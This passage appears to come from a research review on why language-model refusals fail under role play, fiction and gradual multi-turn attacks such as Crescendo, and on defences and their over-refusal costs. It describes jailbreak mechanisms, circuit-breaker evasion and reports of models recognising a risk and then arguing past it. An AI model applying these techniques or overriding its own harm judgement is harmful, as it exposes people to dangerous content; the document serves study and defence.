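The edits that reduced harmful compliance the most also tended to cause the most over-refusal. In Llama, editing the earlier of the two layers tested reduced harmful compliance by 25 to 31 points and raised refusal of harmless requests by about one point. Editing the next layer reduced harmful compliance by 71 to 91 points but raised refusal of harmless requests by about 66. The second edit apparently made the model more likely to refuse in general, without restoring its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

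The frames had already made Gemma's answers to harmless requests poor, which matters when interpreting its 87.4 points. In the military frame, 81.8% of replies before the edit were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and 9.3% were useful. After the edit at one layer, 43.4% of replies offered useful, safe help, but every reply also contained a refusal, so the edit still caused a great deal of over-refusal.

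A much smaller change in Llama had a more selective effect. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For the security exercise, the researchers replaced the outputs of three heads with those recorded without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, and refusal of harmless requests changed by at most 0.4 points. Replacing randomly chosen groups of heads did not have this effect.

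The function of those three heads is unclear. Chowdhury and colleagues thought the heads might distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Transferring the heads' outputs between the two kinds of prompt changed harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points, but transfers between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed it, by 12.5 and 25 points. The study did not identify a complete circuit, because tests for a chain of components leading from these heads to the refusal found none that stood out from the controls.

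### How far the result extends

In the main comparison, the frame wasn't the only difference between conditions for the Llama and Qwen models. Their plain prompts came with a short system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and their framed prompts did not. Gemma's format has no system message, so its two conditions differed only in the frame, and it showed the same pattern. The experiment with the eight combinations kept the system message policy fixed, so it doesn't have this problem.

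The labels and final tests also have weaknesses. For three of the models, the main comparison counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain set phrases. Automatic judges scored the later experiments, and people did not check a representative sample of the scores. Of the 258 requests reserved for the final tests on Llama, 230 had already appeared in earlier analyses, so those tests were not fully independent.

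Extra tests suggest that the pattern extends beyond the four handwritten frames and small models. It also appeared with automatically written role plays on three of the models, and on Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on. Llama-3.1-70B was considerably harder to jailbreak than the smaller models. The security exercise raised its harmful compliance from 2.5% to 34.2%, and it still refused 64.8% of the requests. The successful attacks had much the same internal pattern as on the smaller models, with scores of 0.74 at the request and 0.07 where the answer begins.

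None of the four frames involves writing a story, which is the main gap for fiction. In a story, the model must track characters and events, and the request may be spread over several sentences or never appear in plain words, so the harm signal at the request might be weaker from the start.

### What changes over a conversation

In a conversation that builds gradually, the attacker may never write the forbidden request. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, using Crescendo, an attack some of them had developed. They tested it on Llama-3-8B and a version of that model with circuit breakers, a defence that acts on hidden states.

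To install circuit breakers, developers train the model on harmful exchanges so that its hidden states no longer point the same way as the original model's. The training minimizes

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(R_{\text{original}},R_{\text{new}})\big)$$

where each R is a model's hidden state for the same harmful reply. The value is zero when the two are perpendicular. A second term keeps the states for harmless exchanges close to the original. If the protected model starts to write something harmful, its output should break down. When the researchers asked it directly for one harmful text, it produced nonsense.

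They ran automated Crescendo attacks for ten forbidden requests. Each attack could take at most ten turns and back up after a refusal at most ten times. An automatic scorer counted 64.2% of the attacks on the original model as successful and 54.2% on the circuit-breaker model. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-prompt attacks that the training had not covered.

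The 3.8% and the 54.2% come from different tests, and Crescendo had more chances to succeed in each attack. The scorer's judgments also did not always match the researchers' definition of success. Results for individual requests on the protected model ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%. If all 20 planned attacks per request had counted, these rates would all be multiples of 5%. Most are not, so the figures seem to leave some attacks out. Even with these uncertainties, a defence that blocked nearly all of the single prompts reduced Crescendo's measured success by only ten percentage points. The human red teamers also succeeded against the same defence.

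To see what the conversation changed, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks by hand. They kept the text of the final harmful reply fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. In the notation of the attack loop, where q is a message and r a reply, the model read

$$x_k=(q_{n-k+1},r_{n-k+1},\dots,q_n,r_n)$$

The model's input was only the last message and reply when k = 1, and the whole conversation when k = n. A small classifier then labelled the hidden state of each token in the final reply as harmful or harmless. The researchers had trained the classifier on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges, and it was more than 99% accurate on examples outside its training set.

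The classifier tended to label fewer of the reply's tokens harmful when more turns came before the reply. The largest drop usually came with the first added turn. Replacing the conversation with a direct statement of the forbidden request considerably raised the share of tokens labeled harmful. The reply's wording was the same each time, so the context must have changed how the model represented it.

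This fits the researchers' explanation that no message is explicitly harmful, so the model's states remain in a region associated with harmless text until the forbidden reply is complete. But the classifier was trained only on single exchanges, so it may have reacted partly to the longer conversation. Testing the same reply after an equally long but unrelated chat would help rule that out. All five attacks succeeded, so the study can't show whether failed attacks look different.

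Bullwinkel and colleagues also put the whole history, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. So the text of the earlier turns mattered, but marking part of it as the model's own made almost no difference. This is further evidence against the idea that the model's earlier agreement commits it to complying. Blocking the influence of the earlier replies raised the harmful share in some conversations and had little effect in others, so the attacker's messages seem to account for much of the attack's effect.

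The role-play and Crescendo studies suggest that refusals can fail in two ways. In the professional role plays, the harmful request is explicit, and the model's internal states at that point still distinguish it from a harmless one. In Crescendo, the last message may contain nothing explicitly harmful, and the model represents even its finished reply as mostly harmless. Persuasive rewording, which sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal in Zhao and colleagues' tests, may be an intermediate case. But the studies used different models and measured different tokens, and nobody has yet applied both methods to the same attacks.

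### Persona drift

Both kinds of attack might also change which character the model is playing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a chat model's default persona, the helpful assistant, to a single direction in its hidden states. Deliberate prompting can move the model away from the assistant end of that direction, and so can some kinds of ordinary conversation.

This could help explain why DAN-style personas worked, and why safeguards can weaken in long conversations even when the user isn't trying to break them. If developers taught refusal mainly as part of the assistant's character, a model that has moved away from that character might refuse less.

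The role-play experiments give this idea only limited support. The persona alone raised harmful compliance by 3.7 points, less than the scenario or the instructions did. But its effect was much larger when one of the other parts was present. A scenario or a set of instructions might also shift the model's character without naming a persona. Researchers could test this by measuring a model's position on the assistant axis in Chowdhury and colleagues' eight combinations and at each turn of a Crescendo conversation. They could then move the model back towards the assistant end to see whether refusal returns.

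## Why safety training transfers poorly to fiction and long conversations

Measurements inside a model can show where a refusal fails, but not why refusal training left that weakness. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which make different predictions about which fictional frames should bypass refusals and which training should help prevent this.

### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers two of the best-known explanations, one of which is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of writing than safety training does, so a model can acquire abilities that its refusals don't extend to. For example, its pretraining data may include thousands of screenplays, while its safety training includes no examples of refusing a request for one.

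If this is right, refusals should become less reliable as prompts differ more from the training examples, and teaching a model to refuse in one frame should help mainly in similar frames. A more capable model could also be easier to attack, because it can follow more kinds of prompt.

Wei and colleagues found an example of this last effect using Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. They encoded 32 harmful requests and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to interpret the requests and gave a harmful answer to one. The more capable GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11. The researchers concluded that larger models and more data would not solve the problem unless safety training broadened as well.

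The ReNeLLM experiments bear more directly on fiction. Llama-2 was trained to refuse harmful requests framed as code, and its refusals carried over to requests framed as tables but mostly not to those framed as stories. This is unusually good evidence because the researchers knew which frame they had trained on. Outsiders rarely know what a developer's refusal training contained, so they can explain almost any successful attack after the fact by calling its frame unfamiliar.

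Claude v1.3 shows how narrow a learned refusal can be. Wei and colleagues tested four popular persona prompts from a website for sharing jailbreaks. The most effective one worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. The paper's text reports a 0% success rate on Claude for all role-play attacks, but its table lists 9%, or three requests, for one of the four. Claude also refused a harmless request inside these personas, so it seems to have learned to refuse the persona prompts themselves, regardless of the request. Other kinds of attack still worked, and each of the 32 requests succeeded with at least one attack.

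*K2-V2* (2025), the developers' report on an open language model, describes a similar problem. The model's training included examples meant to build resistance to jailbreaks, but more than half of the safety tests on which it scored below 0.8 were jailbreak tests. The report attributes this to the great variety of jailbreak strategies. The model also scored only 0.11 on a set of harmless prompts worded to look unsafe, so it was refusing too many safe requests as well as too few unsafe ones.

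Attack prompts don't always make models less likely to refuse. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the overall share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, but it fell for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. These models may have detected the harm more easily in the attack prompts, or they may refuse anything that looks like an attack, as Claude v1.3 did. DeepSeek may also have returned empty replies, as it did many times in the fan fiction study, and these would probably count as safe.

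In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026), Shida, Imai and Kansa claim direct support for mismatched generalization. They attacked GPT-OSS-20B with prompts that combined three elements, including an expert persona, and report that the attack success rate rose from 14.3% to 71.4%. They argue that the model had learned to resist each element but not the combination.

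The design can't support that conclusion. The test had ten prompts for each of seven kinds of harm, but the percentages count kinds of harm, so the rise is from one in seven to five in seven. Shida and colleagues do not state how many of the ten prompts had to work for a kind of harm to count. They report a result for only one of the three elements alone, and the two elements other than the persona did as well together as all three. They also suggest that the combination overloads the model's reasoning, but the experiment does not distinguish this explanation from unfamiliarity. It also does not include a version of the model without reinforcement learning. The experiments that varied persona, scenario and instructions separately are better evidence that a frame's parts reinforce one another.

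### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues call their other explanation competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and a prompt can set these aims against one another. A common formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback, simplified here, shows part of the conflict. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(z)]$$

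Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started as, and z is ordinary text from pretraining. D_KL measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β and γ are weights. Only the first term can reward a refusal, and it usually rewards helpfulness too. The other two keep the model close to what it had already learned.

On this account, even a familiar frame can work. A request for a screenplay draws on the model's training to follow instructions, and once the scene has begun, an abrupt refusal would be an implausible continuation. More forceful instructions should therefore make an attack more successful, and removing them should make the model refuse again.

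Wei and colleagues tested this by changing the instructions in their attacks. An attack that told GPT-4 to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase succeeded on 22% of requests, compared with 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. Another, which prohibited the usual wording of a refusal, succeeded on 25% of requests, and on none when its rules were reversed. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but they amount to only five and eight requests out of 32. The results for the professional role plays are also consistent with the prediction, since the closing instructions raised harmful compliance more than the persona or the scenario did when each was added alone.

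This explanation fits fiction poorly because the objectives seldom conflict. A model can write the old baker's lesson in character without giving the quantities. It has to choose between the objectives only when the prompt explicitly requires usable detail. If it supplies that detail without such a requirement, it may have learned to give fuller answers because they earned higher rewards, or it may have failed to detect that the recipe would work outside the story.

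It can also be hard to tell which of the two explanations applies. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and Shida and colleagues both treat an educational pretext as a case of competing objectives. But a model whose refusal training contained no such pretexts could fail in the same way through mismatched generalization. Researchers could separate the explanations by training a model to refuse reliably in one frame and then strengthening the instructions within that frame. If the attack worked again, unfamiliarity with the frame could not fully explain the failure.

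### Shallow refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training is weak because it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama-2 7B opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B opened with a single phrase 96.7% of the time.

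These openings have a large effect even on base models, which have had no safety training. Making base models start with a refusal phrase cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% on Llama-2, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% on Gemma. A base model has learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can make answers look safe just by making the opening phrase more likely.

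To see whether real training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models at each position k of a harmful answer y to a request x:

$$D_k=D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

The two models' next-token probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens of an answer than later in it. The chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more of the beginning of a harmful answer.

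Both the training data and the rewards probably make models less likely to stop a harmful answer once they have started it. People who write example answers almost never begin a harmful one and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. In supervised fine-tuning, the push that an example gives to the score of its next token is proportional to

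$$1-p$$

where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal starts with a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. Once the refusal is under way, a word that the model already expects with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01. The proof by Lyu and colleagues assumes that later probabilities come close to 1, but they treat values of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At 0.5 the later words would still contribute a good deal to training, so the argument explains a tendency to concentrate on the opening, not a complete neglect of the rest.

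Shallow refusal could explain why a model doesn't stop when harmful detail comes up later in a scene. A screenplay opens with a scene heading, so by the time the harmful detail comes up, the model is well past the early positions that safety training changed most. Shallow refusal doesn't explain why the model started the scene instead of refusing. In a prefilling attack, someone else supplies the opening of the answer, but a story prompt leaves the model to choose its own first word.

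If the explanation is right, safety training that covers more of the answer should help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed unsafe text at each position in the answer. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression was on average 2.7 times as strong as after standard preference training, and the models resisted harmful openings better. Such a model might still not stop partway through a story, because a scene may contain nothing harmful for several pages.

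Lyu and colleagues argue that depth alone isn't the cause, since a model can slip into a harmful continuation even after a long refusal. They think developers should train models to recover from any point in an answer. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, calls deeper safety training necessary but not sufficient. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that the evidence comes from selected models and doesn't show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

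Models that assess a request before answering may not have the same weak point. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The training changed token probabilities throughout the assessment, especially near the decision, rather than mainly at the start of the answer. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe to match the new decision. To work on such a model, a fictional frame would need to influence the assessment, and a story-like opening would matter less.

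### Training on single messages

If refusal training consists mainly of single harmful messages, a model may not learn to refuse a harmful request that develops over a conversation. This is a form of mismatched generalization in which the multi-turn format is unfamiliar. If so, models should refuse the same material more often when it appears in one message than when it is spread over several.

Two earlier results count against the simplest version of this idea. Human red teamers' conversations and Crescendo attacks both generally still worked after researchers put each conversation into a single message. But such long messages are also unusual, so they may have been unfamiliar to the models for another reason.

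A better explanation may be that refusal training relies on explicit requests. Both the swear word conversation and RTS-Attack, which uses only one message, mostly failed when the final request was explicit. A model trained on openly harmful requests could miss an unstated one, regardless of the number of turns. If so, developers would need training examples in which the harm builds up gradually, and adding turns to openly harmful examples would help much less.

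GPT-6 Astra's improvement against unfamiliar multi-turn attackers suggests that training on multi-turn attacks can transfer. But new models differ from old ones in many ways, so the improvement can't be credited to multi-turn training alone.

Shida and colleagues report a 98.8% vulnerability rate when harmful tool calls appeared in the middle of legitimate tasks. They attribute it to "contextual inertia", meaning that the model keeps treating the task as legitimate. The same effect could plausibly occur in conversations, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials or compare these results with the same tool calls outside a task.

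### Characters other than the assistant

A base model learns from text by and about many kinds of people, so it can write in many voices. On the simulation account, later training selects one character, the helpful assistant, and refusal is part of that character. A fictional frame then selects a different character, such as a smuggler, who has no reason to refuse. On the competing objectives account, the model is still the assistant and is following an instruction to play a part.

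If the model takes on a character's values, it should refuse more often when playing a scrupulous character than when playing a reckless one, even if the two prompts are equally unfamiliar and ask for the same thing.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, September 2026) offers an accidental test of this. Bose repeated classic psychology experiments on language models and gave some of the models a one-sentence persona, either warm and cooperative or sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with people. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-120B had to divide points between two groups, and it sometimes refused. The groups were either named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky or invented and assigned by a coin flip. The table gives the refusal rates, each based on 160 replies.

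| Groups and prompt | No persona | Agreeable persona | Sceptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painters, experiment not named | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Painters, experiment named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented, experiment not named | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Invented, experiment named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Both personas reduced refusal in all four conditions. Bose says the model refused 5 to 12 times as often without a persona, but the ratio in the last row is only 2.6.

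The results give little support to the idea that the model adopts a character's values. If it did, the sceptical persona should have refused clearly more often than the agreeable one. It refused about three percentage points more often when the prompt didn't name the experiment, and no more often when it did. The personas' traits had a very strong effect in another of Bose's experiments, where the agreeable persona granted a costly request every time and the sceptical one almost never did. Having any persona at all may therefore have reduced refusal, which would fit the idea that models refuse less as they move away from the assistant character. The extra sentence in the prompt might also have reduced refusal by itself. Bose suggests a control with a name but no described traits, which would help to separate these possibilities.

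The task was also harmless, so the personas reduced over-refusal and might not have the same effect on a dangerous request. In the professional role plays, where the requests were harmful, a persona alone had little effect. Claude v1.3's refusals show that a persona doesn't automatically disable safety training.

Another of Bose's results is better evidence that a model can play a part while it has the right answer. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. GPT-OSS-120B never conformed when the prompt presented this as a routine task, but conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. In those replies, it stated the correct answer before going along with the group. Two Llama models almost never did this. GPT-OSS-120B may have been acting like a participant in a famous experiment, or it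 may have read the experiment's name as an instruction to conform, so simulation remains hard to separate from following instructions.

### Whether the model recognizes the harm

A model may comply because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm but the frame leads it to comply anyway. For each explanation of the poor transfer, the table lists what it suggests about which of these happens and a change that should restore refusal if the explanation is right.

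| Explanation | Does the model recognize the harm? | What should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalization | Perhaps not, or it may recognize the harm without refusing | Refusal training in similar frames |
| Competing objectives | Yes | Less forceful instructions |
| Shallow refusal | Yes, at least once the harmful detail appears | Training to stop partway through an answer |
| Training on single messages | Not until late in the conversation, if at all | Stating the overall aim in the last message |
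| Character simulation | Yes, but the character doesn't act on it | Returning the model to the assistant character |

Stating the hazard outright, while changing nothing else, can distinguish the two failures. *SEAM* (2026) tested this with computer-use agents, models that operate software through its screens. When the hazard was not stated, the five proprietary set-ups carried out an action whose harm was visible only on screen in at most 3.6% of tasks. Stating the hazard eliminated these cases, which suggests that the agents had the relevant safety knowledge but had not worked out from the screen that it applied.

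To test whether a model complies with a fictional request because it fails to recognize the real-world use, researchers could add a sentence saying that a reader could follow the character's instructions. If the model then refused, it had probably missed that fact before. If it still complied, a failure to recognize the fact would be a poor explanation. However, the added sentence also works as a safety reminder, so a refusal may have a different cause. A general safety reminder roughly halved DeepInception's score on two models.

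Researchers can also ask a model separately whether a prompt is harmful. GPT-4, for example, complied with many ReNeLLM prompts that it classified as harmful. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) describes the same gap between detecting harm and acting on it, and reports that a defence designed to close that gap blocked 99% of attacks on average. But checking a prompt for harm is a different task from writing a story, so a model's ability to recognize harm when asked doesn't show that it recognized the harm while writing.

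The gap between recognizing a harm and refusing to help with it also depends on the subject. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), open-weight models recognized a harm as wrong but still gave guidance in 4% of cases involving trafficking and 79% of those involving surveillance. Those prompts weren't chosen to test fiction, so this gap may not require a fictional frame. Developers may have trained the models to refuse some recognized harms much more consistently than others.

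Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found that these models often identified a risk and then revised or overrode that judgement later in the same reasoning. The paper calls this "self-jailbreak" and considers it a primary cause of their unsafe answers. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels individual sentences of reasoning to distinguish noting a risk from arguing for answering despite it or presenting the harmful content as acceptable. Applying these labels to a model's reasoning about the same request, with and without a story, could show which of these steps the story makes more common.

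*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a separate label for reasoning that never explicitly recognizes the harm. It also lists as risky any reasoning in which the model rejects the harmful core of a request but considers keeping the persona or scenario and omitting the harmful details. That may be the right response for someone who wants a crime scene in a novel, so the scheme would need adjusting for fiction. Written reasoning is also an incomplete record, since a model can represent harm internally without mentioning it.

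When the request is explicit, the internal measurements described earlier suggest that the fictional frame overrides the refusal even though the model still recognizes the harm. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the harm signal measured at the request largely survived even when a role play removed the refusal. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes that recognizing harm and refusing are separate processes.

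Whether a model appears to represent a gradual conversation as harmful may depend on which tokens researchers examine. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the hidden states of an answer's own tokens indicated harm poorly. When the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, the hidden states at those markers distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones increasingly well as the answer went on. The classifier in the Crescendo study used the reply's own tokens, so the study may have missed a harm signal that inserted markers would reveal when it found that the model represented the reply as mostly harmless. Applying both measurements to the same Crescendo conversation would test this.

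### Reasons for rules and earlier training

A model that learns the reason for a rule, rather than only which phrases to refuse, might apply the rule better in an unfamiliar frame. For example, if it refuses to give a dangerous recipe because a reader could follow it, the same reason applies when the recipe is part of a screenplay.

The available results don't show that explaining rules solves the problem. According to Shida and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason explicitly about safety before answering, yet Ntais's attacker model succeeded on most requests to it. The training may still have helped, but measuring how much would require comparing the model with a version trained on the same requests without the reasoning. Kim and Kim's training on explanations alone reduced false refusals but left safety about the same.

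Cisco found that Grok resisted multi-turn attacks much better with its reasoning mode on. That result measures the effect of reasoning while answering, so it doesn't show whether teaching a model the reasons for its rules improves how those rules generalize.

Wei and colleagues suggested incorporating human values from the start of pretraining, but did not test it. In principle, this could address both of the causes they proposed. The model would learn those values from the same wide range of writing as its abilities, and later safety training would have less to counteract. A direct test would vary only when the model learned the values, keeping its size and the rest of its data fixed, and measure how often it refused harmful requests in stories and conversations unlike any in its safety training. The test would also need to count harmless stories that the model refused, since a model that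 rejected all fiction would score perfectly on the attacks.

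## Defences and what they cost legitimate fiction

A defence against fictional framing has to block attacks without blocking harmless stories. How well it can do both depends partly on its observation scope, meaning how much text it checks before allowing or blocking. This may be one incoming message, the model's reply or a whole conversation.

### Defences for single messages

Luo and colleagues tested two general defences against their fan fiction prompts. Self-Reminder adds a short safety reminder to the system prompt. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the user's prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's replies. The table gives average attack success rates across the eight models.

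| Defence | Older templates | Fan fiction registers | Gap in points | Average ratio across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 73.1% | 45.3 | 3.11 |
| Self-Reminder | 8.0% | 33.7% | 25.7 | 6.31 |
| SmoothLLM | 13.2% | 47.9% | 34.7 | 6.75 |

Self-Reminder cut the success rate of the fan fiction prompts by more than half, and that of the older templates by a larger proportion. Luo and colleagues stress that the ratio between the two rates roughly doubled as a result, but the gap in percentage points shrank.

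The paper recommends scoring defences by this ratio, but the ratio alone can make an effective defence look like a failure. On Llama-3.2-3B, SmoothLLM lowered the fan fiction rate from 66.4% to 3.3%, yet the ratio rose from 3.63 to 5.50 because the rate for the older templates fell proportionally more, to 0.6%.

Both defences still let many attacks through. About a third of the fan fiction prompts succeeded against Self-Reminder, and almost half succeeded against SmoothLLM. On Qwen3.5-9B with SmoothLLM, the fan fiction prompts succeeded 74.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the older templates.

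SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in the prompt, so it is best suited to attacks that depend on an exact string. It is less suited to fictional framing, because a few misspellings don't change what a story means. A safety reminder may make the model more cautious, but it doesn't give the model a new way to tell harmful requests for a scene from harmless ones, which can look very similar.

Luo and colleagues doubt that developers can solve the problem by labelling whole registers unsafe in training, because each of the twelve registers has millions of stories and such labels would block a great deal of ordinary writing. The researchers recommend training models to distinguish harmful from harmless requests within each register, and adding safeguards on the output.

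Filters on incoming messages can also be crude. DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned empty replies to nearly half of the long prompts in the study. If a filter caused this, it might also block novelists who send long, detailed briefs.

The results for the two defences cover only harmful requests, so they don't show how the defences affect harmless ones. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for a version of Self-Reminder adapted to conversations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the reminder lowered the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 44.0%. The share of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts that the model answered in full also fell, from 93.0% to 61.1%. Much of the reminder's effect may therefore come from making the model refuse more often in general.

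### Classifiers that read the reply

A classifier can screen the model's reply for harmful content without determining whether the user really wants a story. It can block a scene in which a character teaches a dangerous process if the scene includes the instructions, and allow it if the character only talks about the process in general terms.

This works only if the classifier detects usable content. In the expert's check of fan fiction replies, the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard missed 60 of the 147 replies that contained harmful, usable material.

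Anthropic trains classifiers from written rules about which content is allowed. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human red teaming for universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on many forbidden questions, but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, this first generation increased computing costs by 23.7%, and participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

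*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer two-stage system. First, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states) scores each exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange.

The new system increases computation by 3.5%, compared with 150% for a design that relies on one large classifier. Testers also found high-risk vulnerabilities at a 43% lower rate, although both rates were so low that they may reflect only a few discoveries. The new system refused 0.05% of real user queries, while the single classifier refused 0.038%.

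Testers found no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model provides. This standard suits fiction well because it measures how much information the attacker obtains, whether the model gives that information in a list or a villain's speech.

The overall refusal rate is a poor measure of how defences affect legitimate fiction, since few users are writing about dangerous subjects. If thrillers about chemical weapons made up 0.1% of queries, a system could refuse half of them and add only 0.05 percentage points to its overall refusal rate. Anthropic also ran these tests itself. It designed the classifiers mainly for subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, so the results may not carry over to fraud or manipulation, where usable content is harder to define.

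### Detectors for whole conversations

Reading a whole conversation can expose gradual escalation, but the cost grows quickly with length. If a model compares every token with every other, a conversation of T turns with L tokens each requires (TL)² comparisons per layer. (Here each message or reply counts as a turn.) Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, reduce this by encoding each turn separately, which requires

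$$T\times L^2$$

With 24 turns of 256 tokens, the number of comparisons falls from about 37.7 million to 1.6 million. A second stage relates summaries of the turns to one another, using individual words where necessary, and adds relatively few comparisons.

The researchers, from the security company Zscaler, tested the detector on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. It detected 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. A simpler version of the detector that averaged the turn summaries detected only 75.6%. Much of the benefit therefore came from how the second stage combines the turns.

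The comparison with Opus probably favours the new detector, because many of the detector's training and test conversations came from the same collections. Hu and colleagues removed close matches between the two sets, but the detector could still learn the general style of each collection.

False alarms would also make up a much larger share of its warnings in everyday use, where attacks are rarer than the 42% in the test. If r is the share of attacks that a detector catches, f is its false-alarm rate and π is the share of conversations that are attacks, then the share of flagged conversations that are attacks is

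$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would flag about 30 harmless conversations for every attack it caught. Developers might therefore do better to check flagged conversations more closely instead of refusing them.

The 2.8% rate also combines all kinds of harmless conversation. About half the jailbreaks in the training data came from a category that includes fictional and role-play frames, so the detector may flag harmless collaborative stories more often than other harmless conversations.

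Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a defence that requires no additional training. At each turn, a model scores the current message from 1 to 5 and judges whether the conversation so far shows malicious intent. In some cases it also judges whether the target's last reply could contribute to harm. The defence combines these judgments into a risk score:

$$F=R+\left(1-\frac{R-1}{4}\right)\Omega$$

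R is the score for the current message, and Ω is larger when the earlier conversation looks unsafe. The earlier conversation therefore matters most when the current message looks harmless, and adds nothing when that message already has the top score. The defence also adds a penalty if the risk doesn't fall over three consecutive turns.

The defence reduced X-Teaming's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B from 86.7–100% to 0.2–4.0%. It first detected most of these attacks at the second message, which supports reading beyond the opening message. Refusals on XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that can sound unsafe, rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models.

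The defence would be frustrating for a writer to use. Its checks take about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama. Once it refuses one message, it refuses every message that follows. This rule reduced X-Teaming's success on Llama from 5.2% to 1.6% in one test, but XSTest can't measure how the rule affects harmless conversations because each of its questions is a separate message. If a harmless story had a 2% chance of a false alarm at each turn, a writer would have a 33% chance of being locked out of the conversation within 20 turns. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative for general use.

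### Safety training on conversations

TRACE trains the target model itself to assess each conversation before it replies. The model lists signs of manipulation and rates how plausible a harmless and a harmful interpretation of the user's aim are. It then answers fully, answers within limits or refuses.

Miah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 attack conversations from five methods, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones about sensitive subjects. Reinforcement learning penalised the model twice as heavily for underestimating the risk by one point as for overestimating it by one. Refusing a request it should have answered also reduced the reward.

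To test whether the training would transfer, they left Foot-in-the-Door and AMA, another automated attack, out of it. They compared TRACE with X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard, which were also trained on multi-turn attacks, and with STAIR, which trains a model to reason about the safety of single prompts. The third and fourth columns cover the attacks left out of TRACE's training.

| Defence | Five attacks in TRACE's training (average) | Foot-in-the-Door | AMA | Harmless prompts answered in full |
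|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 80.8% | 48.3% | 93.0% |
| X-Guard | 50.0% | 37.5% | 23.3% | 87.5% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 37.3% | 47.5% | 28.3% | 78.8% |
| STAIR | 35.2% | 24.2% | 20.0% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 12.5% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 93.3% |

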